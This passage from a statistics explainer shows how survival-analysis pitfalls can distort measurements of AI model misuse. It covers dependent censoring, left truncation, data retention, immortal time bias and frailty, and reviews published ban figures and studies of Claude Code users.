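exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂)

If the first cause were the only one, the chance of surviving to age t would be exp(−λt). An analyst who assumes the causes are independent will instead calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2), even with unlimited data. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the true chance of surviving to age 10 is 37%, but the analyst will calculate 14%.

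Without the assumption, an analyst can still calculate limits. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, use bounds that Peterson derived in 1976:

share with an observed event by t ≤ net risk at t ≤ share with an observed event or an exit by t

The lower bound is the risk if nobody who left would have had the event by t, and the upper bound is the risk if everyone who left would have. For the accounts with 2% monthly incidents and 10% monthly departures, the bounds at month 12 are 13.1% and 78.4%. The lower bound equals the crude risk because both count only the incidents that happened. The data alone allow no tighter bounds, though Willems and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are usually too wide to be informative.

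Outside knowledge can narrow them. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) does this for patients by asking experts for the longest time that someone could be expected to survive after leaving a study. A developer could instead set limits on the hazard of people who leave:

| Monthly hazard after leaving | Net risk at 12 months |
|---|---|
| Zero | 13.1% |
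| 1%, half that of accounts that stay | 17.5% |
| 2%, the same | 21.5% |
| 6%, three times as high | 35.1% |
| Certain to have an incident at once | 78.4% |

If the developer can justify a range from half to three times the usual hazard, the net risk is between 17.5% and 35.1%. Linked second accounts could provide some evidence for this range, but people who return may differ from those who stay away.

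### Published ban figures

Developers' transparency reports show how many accounts they close, but only in broad totals. Anthropic gave its first half-yearly figures in *Platform Security* (2025) and later ones in editions of *System Trust and Reporting* from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
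| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Not all of them were for misuse, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. The August 2025 edition mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the two later editions add the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The wording changed one period before the latest jump, so it can't explain the jump. The totals don't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were for misuse. For an analyst studying misuse, a ban for confirmed misuse is an event and a ban for an unsupported location is a competing event,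 so the hazard can't be calculated from their combined total.

The number of mistaken bans is also uncertain, because users appealed only about 3.5% of bans in the first half of 2026. If every overturned ban was a mistake, at least 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total, were wrong. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, about 1.2 million were wrong, but the true number is probably lower because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed, but those include decisions about individual posts as well as accounts.

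OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of child-safety reports and government data requests for the first half of 2026, but no total for banned accounts or appeals. OpenAI's EU figures are hard to use as a substitute because they count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

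An increase in bans has several possible explanations, and each should leave different evidence in a developer's own records. Suppose that 100 accounts start misusing a model every month, and reviewers ban each one three months later:

| What changes | Monthly bans | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse becomes twice as common | Rise to 200 after three months | More bans per account |
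| The number of accounts doubles | Rise to 200 after three months | Same number of bans per account |
| Reviewers take one month instead of three | 300 in the month of the change, then 100 again | Less time between first violation and ban |
| A new rule covers twice as many accounts | Rise to 200 | The old rule, applied to the same accounts, still gives 100 |

In the third row, bans triple for a month while harm falls, because the number of abusive accounts open at any time drops from 300 to 100.

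Rules and detection methods change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Referrals could therefore rise even if users' behavior stays the same. Anthropic's child-safety reports for early 2026 include 2,018 from a classifier that finds previously unknown images, a category that earlier editions did not list separately. Errors can also add bans. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI incorrectly suspended some accounts and then restored them.

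Anthropic's public totals do not include the number of accounts, the reason for each ban or the time it took to detect a violation, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right for the eightfold rise. The detailed case studies in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) can't make up for the missing data, because the report covers the most notable and novel cases and describes them as not typical of misuse.

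## Logs that start late or are deleted

Bans and departures also distort the data when they happen before logging begins, because those accounts never appear in the log. This is called left truncation. The older accounts in the log are those that lasted until logging began, so the risk in an account's first months looks lower than it was. Statisticians call the late start of observation delayed entry.

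### Counting accounts from the day they become visible

Suppose a developer starts logging on 1 July, closes any account that misuses the model, and examines the log at the end of December. It contains five accounts:

| Account | Opened | Age when first observed | Outcome | Age at outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 July | 0 months | First misuse | 2 months |
| B | 1 July | 0 months | Clean when the log ends | 6 months |
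| C | 1 June | 1 month | First misuse | 4 months |
| D | 1 April | 3 months | Clean when the log ends | 9 months |
| E | 1 February | 5 months | First misuse | 8 months |

An analyst who counts every account from the day it opened will put all five in the risk set at two months. But D and E were already older than that when logging began. If either had misused the model at two months, it would have closed before July and would not be in the log. They belong in the risk set only at ages when the log could have recorded their misuse. *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model* describes the corrected risk set, which includes only subjects who have already entered the study. An account counts at age t if

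L < t ≤ T

where L is its age when first observed and T is its age at the event or at the end of observation. The Kaplan-Meier calculation is otherwise the same:

| Age at misuse | At risk, counted from opening | S(t) | At risk, counted from first observation | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 | 0.80 | 3 (A, B, C) | 0.67 |
| 4 months | 4 | 0.60 | 3 (B, C, D) | 0.44 |
| 8 months | 2 | 0.30 | 2 (D, E) | 0.22 |

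The correction raises the estimated share of accounts that misuse the model within four months from 40% to 56%. The person-time rate needs the same correction. Counting from when each account opened gives three events in 29 account-months, or 0.10 a month. The developer observed only 20 of those months, so the corrected rate is 0.15 a month.

For models fitted by maximum likelihood, *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) divides each subject's likelihood contribution by S(L), the probability of lasting until observation began. If the hazard is constant, this gives the same hazard estimate as dividing the number of events by the total months observed.

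The error can be large in bigger samples too. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes a simulation in which late entry hid 42.4% of cases. The true median time to the event was 25. Ignoring late entry gave an estimate of 31.25, and correcting the risk set gave 24.44.

Adding account age to a statistical model as an explanatory variable does not solve the problem. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* makes this point about cancer survivors who entered a study a median of eight years after diagnosis. People who died in those years could not take part, and no variable measured on the survivors can correct for their absence.

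The corrected estimate can be unstable at young ages, when few accounts are under observation. If A had been the only account observed at two months, the curve would have fallen to zero and stayed there. An analyst can avoid this by starting later, for example by estimating how many of the accounts that are clean at three months are still clean at twelve.

The correction also assumes that entry time is unrelated to risk among accounts with the same recorded characteristics. In simulations, *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* found no bias when the model included the variables that linked entry to survival, and severe bias when the model ignored delayed entry. If a developer first turns on logging for customers it already suspects, it needs to record that suspicion and include it in the model.

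Some accounts stay open after their users misuse a model, so if the log starts in July, an account's first logged misuse may be its tenth. If the developer still has a list of earlier violations, it can remove the accounts on that list from the risk set for a first misuse. Otherwise, it can measure only the rate of all misuse from July onward.

### Retention windows

Deleting old records has the same effect as starting the log late, except that the start date moves forward every day. With 30 days of records, an account that opened a year ago is visible only from about its eleventh month, and one that closed two months ago is not visible at all.

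For some business customers, the developer stores neither prompts nor answers after returning the answer, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that 30 days of retention has been required for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, including for many customers that previously had no logs. A customer that had used Claude for a year by then would enter the log with an account age of 12 months. Some customers later left the log again, as Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on two of these models until a new monitoring system is ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Their records are left-truncated and right-censored, and demand for the exemption was strongest in regulated industries, whose risk may differ from that of other customers.

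Developers also keep some kinds of data much longer than others. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these limits for consumer accounts:

| Data | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Conversations the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Conversations flagged as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classifier scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Data submitted with feedback, such as a thumbs down | 5 years |

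Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not keep business customers' API conversations with Claude by default, except those with its most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, including classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default.

An archive that keeps some conversations longer than others cannot give a rate of misuse on its own. Suppose a model has a million conversations a month and a classifier flags 0.1% of them. The developer keeps ordinary conversations for one month and flagged ones for 24. After two years, the archive holds 999,000 ordinary conversations and 24,000 flagged ones, so 2.3% of its contents are flagged.

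Unequal retention also undermines re-scoring, the method described earlier for comparing months before and after a classifier change. Suppose misuse is constant at 100 conversations a month, and that the old classifier caught 60% of them and the new one catches 90%. The new classifier finds 90 cases this month. Of the 100 cases from a month last year, only the 60 that the old classifier caught still exist, and the new one finds about 54 of those. Leaving aside false flags, misuse appears to have risen by two-thirds. The developer could have prevented this by keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations for as long as the flagged ones.

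Analysts who want a long history tend to use whichever data is kept longest. For example, researchers studying disempowerment in Claude conversations used feedback data for their historical trend. But people who click a feedback button may differ from those who don't, and the share who click can change.

Retention rules also change. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic kept feedback for ten years, not five. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but a court ordered it to preserve them after a demand from *The New York Times*. A developer should log the date of every rule change, because the change can produce a step in any series built from stored text.

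### Data that later bans remove

Many datasets leave out accounts that the developer has since banned. In a study of misuse, leaving them out removes more of the misuse from older months than from recent ones.

Suppose a product always has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are misusing it. Every six months the developer bans half of the misusing accounts, and new ones take their place. An analyst now calculates past rates using only accounts that are still open:

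| Data from | Accounts misusing the model then | Of these, not banned since | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25% |
| 9 months ago | 1,000 | 354 | 0.36% |
| 6 months ago | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50% |
| 3 months ago | 1,000 | 707 | 0.71% |
| Now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% |

Misuse appears to quadruple in a year, although it has not changed. An analyst who repeats the analysis next year will find another fourfold rise. Reporting delay lowers the most recent counts, so the two errors can partly cancel out in a dataset that has both.

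Analysts can check for deletion by calculating the same month's rate twice, some months apart. If March's rate is 1% when calculated in April and 0.5% when calculated in October, deletion is probably the reason. Analysts can fix this by including banned accounts in every past month in which they were active, or by saving each month's counts before later bans can change them.

*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) measures how deletion changes the record of what people posted on Twitter. Elmas started with an archive that had saved a random 1% of tweets as users posted them, then checked which were still available in October 2021. Of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, 61% remained. Only 15% of tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory remained, because Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. In the datasets for which Twitter gave reasons, account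 suspensions explained 54% of the missing tweets and users' own deletions 34%.

Even so, the share of harmful content usually changed little, because other tweets were disappearing too. The largest fall in hate speech was from 17.5% of tweets to 13.2%. In the QAnon data the share rose by 5.4 percentage points. Elmas suggests that the QAnon promoters Twitter removed may have written in a positive tone, while critics of the theory, who stayed, did not. A distortion as large as the one in the table above therefore requires bans to target the behavior the analyst is counting. That is likely when one classifier both triggers the bans and supplies the data for the chart.

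### The exclusion rules in a study of ChatGPT use

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe a sample that would have this problem if someone reused it to study misuse. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Language models classified the messages, so that no person had to read them. The sample leaves out:

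- users whose accounts were banned or deactivated
- conversations that users had deleted
- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages
- users who gave their age as under 18
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in

The study examined what people use ChatGPT for and how that differs between sign-up cohorts. The exclusions protect privacy, and they don't undermine its findings, because it did not measure misuse and few people are likely to be banned for asking for recipes or help with an email.

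The first two exclusions would matter a great deal in a study of misuse. If the researchers applied them when they drew the sample, an account active in May 2024 had to go more than a year without a ban to be included, while one active in June 2025 had to go only a short time. At the ban rate in the table above, only about one in five of the accounts misusing ChatGPT in May 2024 would remain. Users may also be more likely to delete conversations that broke the rules than other conversations.

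The last exclusion shows how a log that starts late can affect a trend. People could use ChatGPT without an account from April 2024, but the researchers had those messages only from March 2025. Including them would have added a new group of users to the last few months, so the researchers left them out. This keeps the trend consistent, but the trend applies only to people who log in. Misuse may be more common among people without accounts, since they lose little if banned.

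Chatterji and colleagues also combine shares from the filtered sample with exact counts of all messages on consumer plans. This is reasonable for estimating how many messages concern work, but an analyst who did the same for misuse would apply the low rate among surviving accounts to a total that includes messages from banned accounts.

### Users who turned on a safety setting

Sorting users by something they did later can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a developer finds that users who enabled a safety setting had fewer incidents than those who never did. To enable the setting in month 6, an account must first go five months without an incident that removes it from the data. *Problem of immortal time bias in cohort studies* (Lévesque, Hanley and colleagues, 2010) defines immortal time as a period of follow-up in which, by design, the outcome cannot occur. The bias comes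 from crediting that period to the treatment. Andersen and colleagues think this kind of mistake may be the most common reason for invalid survival analyses.

Take 1,000 accounts and a setting that does nothing. In the first six months, 200 accounts have a first incident. Half of the remaining 800 then enable the setting, and in the next six months 80 accounts in each half have a first incident. If incidents fall evenly within each period, the results are:

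| Method | Setting on | Setting off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with an incident, by whether the account ever enabled the setting | 80/400 = 20% | 280/600 = 47% | 0.43 |
| Monthly rate, with all of an enabling account's time counted as "on" | 80/4,560 = 1.8% | 280/5,160 = 5.4% | 0.32 |
| Monthly rate, with time before the switch counted as "off" | 80/2,160 = 3.7% | 280/7,560 = 3.7% | 1.00 |
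| Share with an incident after month 6, among accounts clean at month 6 | 80/400 = 20% | 80/400 = 20% | 1.00 |

Under the first two methods, the setting appears to prevent more than half of all incidents. The third method treats the setting as a **time-varying exposure**. It splits each account's record when the setting changes, just as records are split at a model release in a Lexis diagram, and counts each piece toward the setting in force at the time.

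The fourth method is a **landmark analysis**. The analyst picks a fixed account age (the landmark), keeps the accounts still under observation and free of incidents at that age, groups them by their setting at that age, and counts only later incidents. This method is easy to explain, but it discards the 200 early incidents. It also counts users who enable the setting after the landmark as "off", which can hide a real effect.

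Medicine has a well-documented example. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) re-examined a study of 22,620 patients in Ontario who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The study counted patients who filled a prescription for inhaled steroids within 90 days as users from the day they left hospital, and it found a 29% lower risk of death among users.

Suissa shows the error with rounded numbers. Users and nonusers each have 9,000 person-years of follow-up. With 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among nonusers, the death rates are 11.1 and 15.6 per 100 person-years. If users waited an average of 45 days for their first prescription, 1,500 of their person-years came before any treatment. Moving those years to the nonusers makes both rates 13.3 per 100 person-years (1,000/7,500 and 1,400/10,500).

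These numbers are an illustration, but Suissa found the same result in the records of 979 patients in Saskatchewan. The original method gave a hazard ratio of 0.69 for death or readmission, a 31% reduction, while the time-varying method gave 1.00, or no reduction. A randomized trial of 6,112 patients later found that the steroids did not reduce deaths.

Leaving out the period before treatment does not solve the problem any more than misclassifying it does. Suissa describes a second study that compared patients with a prescription on the day they left hospital with patients who never got one during the year. It excluded 2,769 people who got one later in the year, along with the many months they survived untreated. A developer would make the same error by comparing accounts that enabled a setting at sign-up with accounts that never enabled it.

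The time-varying method can still mislead if risk changes with account age. Suppose older accounts are safer, so that only 40 accounts in each half of the example, instead of 80, have an incident after month 6. The monthly rate is then 1.8% with the setting on and 3.1% with it off, because most of the "off" time comes from the riskier early months. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* warns about this problem in studies that assume a constant rate. Comparing "on" and "off" accounts of the same age removes the difference. A Cox model, a standard regression for hazards, makes this comparison automatically if account age is its time scale.

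None of these methods makes the two groups of users alike. Cautious people may be more likely to turn on a safety setting, and they might have had fewer incidents even without it. The timing of the switch can also matter. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) points out that people use chatbots in bursts, so whatever prompts one action, such as an upcoming trip, also prompts the activity that follows. A user who changes a setting at the start of a busy week will have more conversations afterward and more chances of an incident. Comparing that user with someone who was equally active in the days before the switch removes much of this effect.

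Lévesque and colleagues took a flawed method from a diabetes study and applied it to painkillers and stomach medicines. Neither has any known benefit for diabetes, but both seemed to slow the disease. A developer could test its own analysis the same way, by running it on a setting that can't affect safety, such as a dark color scheme. If dark mode also seems to prevent incidents, the method is at fault.

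### What to keep after deleting the text

Privacy and measurement conflict because some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the two largest American developers took different positions in the summer of 2026. Anthropic required that logs be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software looks for patterns in text that the customer stores or encrypts, and OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's later system also lets customers store the data themselves and sends alerts directly to them.

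These designs allow detection without showing the text to the developer's staff, but they make rates harder to interpret. A developer that sees only alerts can't tell how many were false unless customers report what they found. It also can't re-score old conversations after changing its classifier.

Most of the methods described so far don't need the text once someone has classified it. As *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains, a rate for any interval requires only the number of events and the total time at risk. A developer could keep these counts for each combination of calendar month, account age and model version:

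| Count | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Accounts entering observation, with new accounts separate from old ones that logging has just reached | Corrects the risk set for delayed entry |
| Accounts leaving observation, by reason | Separates bans, closures, deletions and the end of logging |
| First events and all events, by classifier version | Gives the numerator |
| Account-months and conversations | Gives the denominator |

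The size of the risk set at any age is the number of accounts that entered at younger ages minus the number that left or had the event, so we can calculate it without knowing which accounts they were. In the five-account example, four accounts entered before the age of four months and one had already misused the model, which leaves three, as before.

The developer should never revise these totals when it later bans an account or a user deletes a conversation. Anthropic's consumer policy allows the company to keep anonymized or de-identified data longer for research and statistics, but a table that divides people too finely may not be anonymous.

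Small cells can identify individuals. For their data on users' jobs, Chatterji and colleagues could see results only for groups of at least 100 people. A similar limit on misuse counts would hide most cells. If 0.2% of accounts have a first misuse in a given month, a cell needs 50,000 accounts to contain 100 cases. Hiding only the cells with few cases would remove the safest months and make the average misuse rate too high. It is better to merge neighboring age bands or months until every cell is large enough, using the same bands throughout.

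A table of counts is useful only for answering questions its designers anticipated. For example, it can't show whether a safety setting works unless it separates time with the setting on from time with it off. It also preserves the classifier's mistakes, so a developer that changes its classifier needs to do the side-by-side run described earlier while it still has the text.

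## Rates among long-term users, and who is left to be measured

A table of counts by account age can show the event rate falling as accounts get older even if no account becomes safer. Accounts most likely to have an event tend to have it early and leave the risk set, which lowers the average risk of the accounts that remain. Statisticians call this depletion of susceptibles.

Suppose a developer opens 10,000 accounts and closes each one at its first confirmed misuse. For 1,000 of them, the hazard of confirmed misuse is 20% a month, and for the other 9,000 it is 1%. Each account's hazard stays constant, and no account closes for any other reason.

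| Month | High-risk accounts left | Low-risk accounts left | First misuses | Group hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 290 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 512 | 8,733 | 190 | 2.1% |
| 7 | 262 | 8,473 | 137 | 1.6% |
| 13 | 69 | 7,977 | 94 | 1.2% |

The group's hazard falls by 60% in a year. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, write it as a weighted average:

group hazard = π(t) · h₁(t) + (1 − π(t)) · h₂(t)

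Here h₁ and h₂ are the hazards of the two kinds of account, and π(t) is the share of the remaining accounts that are high-risk. In the example, π falls from 10% to 0.9%, so the group's hazard approaches 1%.

In one of their examples, the longer released prisoners go without reoffending, the lower their rate of reoffending. People may reform gradually, but the rate would also fall if some had reformed before release and others never would, even with each person's hazard staying constant.

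Depletion can even hide the fact that a model is getting worse. Suppose every account's hazard in the example above rises by 5% of its value each month, so that by month 13 it is 80% higher than at the start. The group's hazard still falls over that period, from 2.9% to 1.9%.

A successful safeguard can also raise the misuse rate measured later among long-term users. Suppose a new check halves the hazard of high-risk accounts, but only for their first six months. More of them then survive to month 7, when the whole group's hazard is 2.1% instead of the 1.6% in the table. A developer looking at accounts older than six months would see more misuse and might blame the latest model. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same effect in medicine, where saving frail children can raise death rates among adults and make it seem that care for older people has got worse.

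### Frailty models

Real accounts do not come in just two kinds. A frailty model gives each account its own multiplier, Z, called its frailty, so that the account's hazard is Z · h(t). The usual choice for Z is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers, with a mean of 1. Then

group hazard = h(t) / (1 + θH(t))

- **h(t)** is the hazard at age t of an account with a frailty of 1.
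- **H(t)** is the cumulative hazard, the total of h from the account's opening to age t.
- **θ** (theta) is the variance of frailty. If θ is 0, all accounts are alike and the group's hazard equals h(t).

An account with frailty Z is still clean at age t with probability e^(−ZH(t)). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives S(t) = (1 + θH(t))^(−1/θ). The group's hazard is the rate at which −log S(t) increases, which gives the formula.

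In the two-group example, the average starting hazard is 0.029 a month. The variance of frailty is the variance of the hazards divided by the square of their average, or 3.86. After 12 months, H is 12 × 0.029 = 0.348, and the formula gives 0.029 / (1 + 3.86 × 0.348) = 1.2% a month, which matches the table. But after five years, the gamma model gives 0.4% and the two-group model gives 1.0%. Both models may fit a year of data about equally well, so a forecast for older accounts depends heavily on which one the analyst assumes.

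Combining the formulas for S(t) and the group's hazard gives a quick way to judge how much depletion matters:

group hazard = h(t) × S(t)^θ

If 98% of accounts have not yet misused the model and θ is 3.86, the group's hazard is only about 7% lower than it would be without depletion. The effect is much larger when a few accounts account for nearly all the risk. Suppose 1% of accounts have a monthly hazard of 20% and the rest never misuse the model, so θ is 99. The group's hazard then falls from 0.20% to 0.014% in 12 months, a drop of 93%, although fewer than 1% of accounts have misused the model.

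### Hazard ratios in randomized comparisons

Randomly assigned groups start out alike but may not stay that way. Suppose a developer gives a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts, and the safeguard permanently halves the hazard of every account that receives it. Both groups start with the same mix of accounts as in the earlier table.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Ratio |
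|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in month 1 | 2.9% | 1.45% | 0.50 |
| Hazard in month 13 | 1.16% | 0.81% | 0.69 |
| Share with a misuse in the first 12 months | 19.5% | 12.4% | 0.64 |

The safeguard has kept more high-risk accounts in the data, which makes it look as if it is wearing off. After 12 months, 28% of the high-risk accounts with the safeguard are still clean, compared with 7% in the other half. The last row is a fair comparison because its denominator includes every account assigned at the start.

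Hernán brought this problem to wide attention in a 2010 commentary on the hazard ratio, which is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in another. The main example was the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women past menopause to combined hormone therapy or a placebo. Wiener (2023), in *The hazards of hazard ratios*, lists the ratios for coronary heart disease:

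| Year of the trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio, hormones vs. placebo | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 1.24 |

Read literally, the hazard ratios would mean that hormones nearly double the risk of heart disease at first and protect against it after five years. Hernán explains that each year's ratio compares only women who have not yet had heart disease. If hormones brought on the disease early in the most susceptible women, fewer of them would later remain in the hormone group than in the placebo group. The hormone group's hazard could then be lower even if hormones were still harming the women who took them.

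Depletion can produce this pattern, but it probably explains little of it in this trial. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials of the same size, with the same 335 coronary events and a constant true ratio of 1.81. They added an unmeasured trait that multiplied a woman's risk by 25, and varied how common the trait was. Of 6,000 simulated trials, only one gave an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none gave a final ratio as low as 0.70. Few susceptible women can have left the risk set in the real trial, because only about 2% of the women in it had a coronary event.

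Abrahamowicz and colleagues suggest other causes. By the trial's end, 42% of the women assigned to hormones had stopped taking them, which would pull the ratio toward 1. The hormones' effect may also have changed over time. The final ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14, so the apparent protection may be due to chance.

Their simulations are less reassuring for misuse than for medicine. They found large biases only when the unmeasured trait multiplied risk at least 15-fold, an effect they say epidemiologists almost never report. But someone who opens an account to run a fraud scheme may easily be hundreds of times more likely to misuse the model than an ordinary customer. Depletion can then be severe even when misuse is rare, as in the example where 1% of accounts carry all the risk.

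Hormone research also shows that the bias from missing early use depends on the outcome being measured. Many women in earlier observational studies were already taking hormones when the studies began, so the studies missed their first months of use. *Point*, a commentary on such studies, explains that they gave badly wrong results for heart attacks, where the hazard ratio reversed over time. Their results for strokes, blood clots, and breast and colon cancer agreed with those of randomized trials. A developer that has checked its long-term users for one kind of misuse therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

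### Claude Code users by experience

Selection can also affect measures that exclude no one, because users choose when to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by how many sessions they have had. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

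Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The company says the increase in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may just be adjusting the settings to their preferences, and that experienced users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

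The survivor explanation is that people who like to let an agent work alone use it more and stay longer, while those who check every step get tired of it. Suppose each user's auto-approval rate stays constant, at 50% of sessions for 250 of 1,000 new users and 10% for the other 750. The average across all 1,000 is 20%. If 150 of the first group and 50 of the second eventually reach 750 sessions, the average among those 200 is 40%, which matches the increase Anthropic found.

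The way Anthropic measured experience makes such selection likely. Its data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results on 18 February 2026. Someone who signed up on the first eligible day would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. The right-hand end of the chart therefore contains only very heavy users, and lighter users who joined the same day are missing from it even if they are still active.

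The two explanations make different predictions about the same people. In this table, 200 of 1,000 new users eventually reach 750 sessions:

| Explanation | First 50 sessions of people who reach 750 | The same people at about 750 sessions | First 50 sessions of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Survivors only | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Half of each | 30% | 40% | 17.5% |

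All three rows would produce the same published result, 20% for new users and 40% for experienced ones. Another test is whether a given person interrupts more often after turning on auto-approval. They should if people replace approval with monitoring, but their interruption rate should stay about the same if careful professionals have always done both.

Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could run both tests, but its published curves group all users by experience. Those curves are good evidence that heavy users supervise the agent differently from new users, but much weaker evidence that using the agent changes how people supervise it.

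Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that an automatic alternative to manual review is now the default on several plans. A user tracked across that change could appear to have become more trusting without having changed any settings, so the data series will need a break at that point.

### Long-term users in the Economic Index

Anthropic discusses selection more directly in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. In the March 2026 edition, Massenkoff, Lyubich and colleagues studied conversations from one week in February. They compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using Claude's own judgment of whether each conversation succeeded. The long-term users had a higher success rate by:

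- 5 percentage points with no adjustment
- 3 points when comparing conversations about the same narrow task
- 4 points after also adjusting for the model, type of use and country

The researchers favor learning by doing as an explanation, but they say early adopters may be more technical and the people who stay may be those Claude serves well. They also say they don't observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped using Claude. They think the adjustments rule out simple versions of this problem, such as long-term users bringing easier tasks, and that future data should separate learning from selection more clearly. The Decoder, a news site, left out this uncertainty and described good results as "a skill that improves with practice".

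Adjusting for the task does not account for differences between users. Suppose that on the same task, half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Over six months, 70% of the more successful users stay, but only 30% of the others do. The remaining users then succeed 74% of the time. This is the same four-point gap as in the adjusted result, even though no user has learned anything. Some selection of this kind is likely, since bad experiences drive users away.

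The choice of week may also have affected the comparison, because it overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. These brought in many first-time users, some of whom may have been only casually interested. Massenkoff and colleagues found similar results however they defined a long-term user, so the six-month cut-off is unlikely to have caused the gap. However, every definition leaves out the people who quit.

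Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps estimate how much selection would be needed to explain the gap. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, with Claude rating how well each user seemed to understand the task. After adjustment for the kind of work and other factors, novice sessions were at least partly successful 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. If the same difference applied to the Economic Index data, selection on expertise alone would have to be strong to explain the whole four-point gap, with novice conversations about 28 percentage points less common among long-term users.

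That calculation can't settle the question, because people can gain expertise by using Claude. The expertise rating also comes from the session itself and depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly could make its user look like a novice. With fewer than two sessions per person on average, the study mostly compares different people instead of following the same people over time.

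### Following the same users

The most direct remedy is to measure change within each user. The simplest version is a panel restricted to users who are present at both dates. Suppose 1,000 people open accounts in January, and all of them have equal numbers of conversations while they remain active. Their flags per 1,000 conversations are:

| Users | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| 200 who leave before September | 12 | no data |
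| 800 who stay | 2 | 3 |
| All active users | 4 | 3 |

The rate among active users falls by a quarter, while the people who stay get 50% worse. Only the panel reveals the increase.

The panel includes only people who stay, so it can miss a problem that causes people to leave. Suppose 900 users each have two flags per 1,000 conversations in March. By August, the rate for 50 of them has risen to 40 and the developer bans them, while the other 850 stay at two. A panel of users present in both March and September shows no change, even though the average across all 900 reached 4.1 in August.

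To include those 50 users, an analyst can use every month in which a user was active, up to and including the last, instead of requiring everyone to reach the final date. A common regression for this is:

log(expected events) = log(exposure) + αᵢ + β · account age

αᵢ is a separate constant for each user i, so a user with many flags in every month gets a high αᵢ. The slope β measures how the rate changes as the same user's account gets older. If a user has six flags in the first half of the year and three in the second, with equal use in each, that is evidence of a decline regardless of which other users leave. Users who are never flagged contribute nothing to β, because they have no flags to divide between early and late months.

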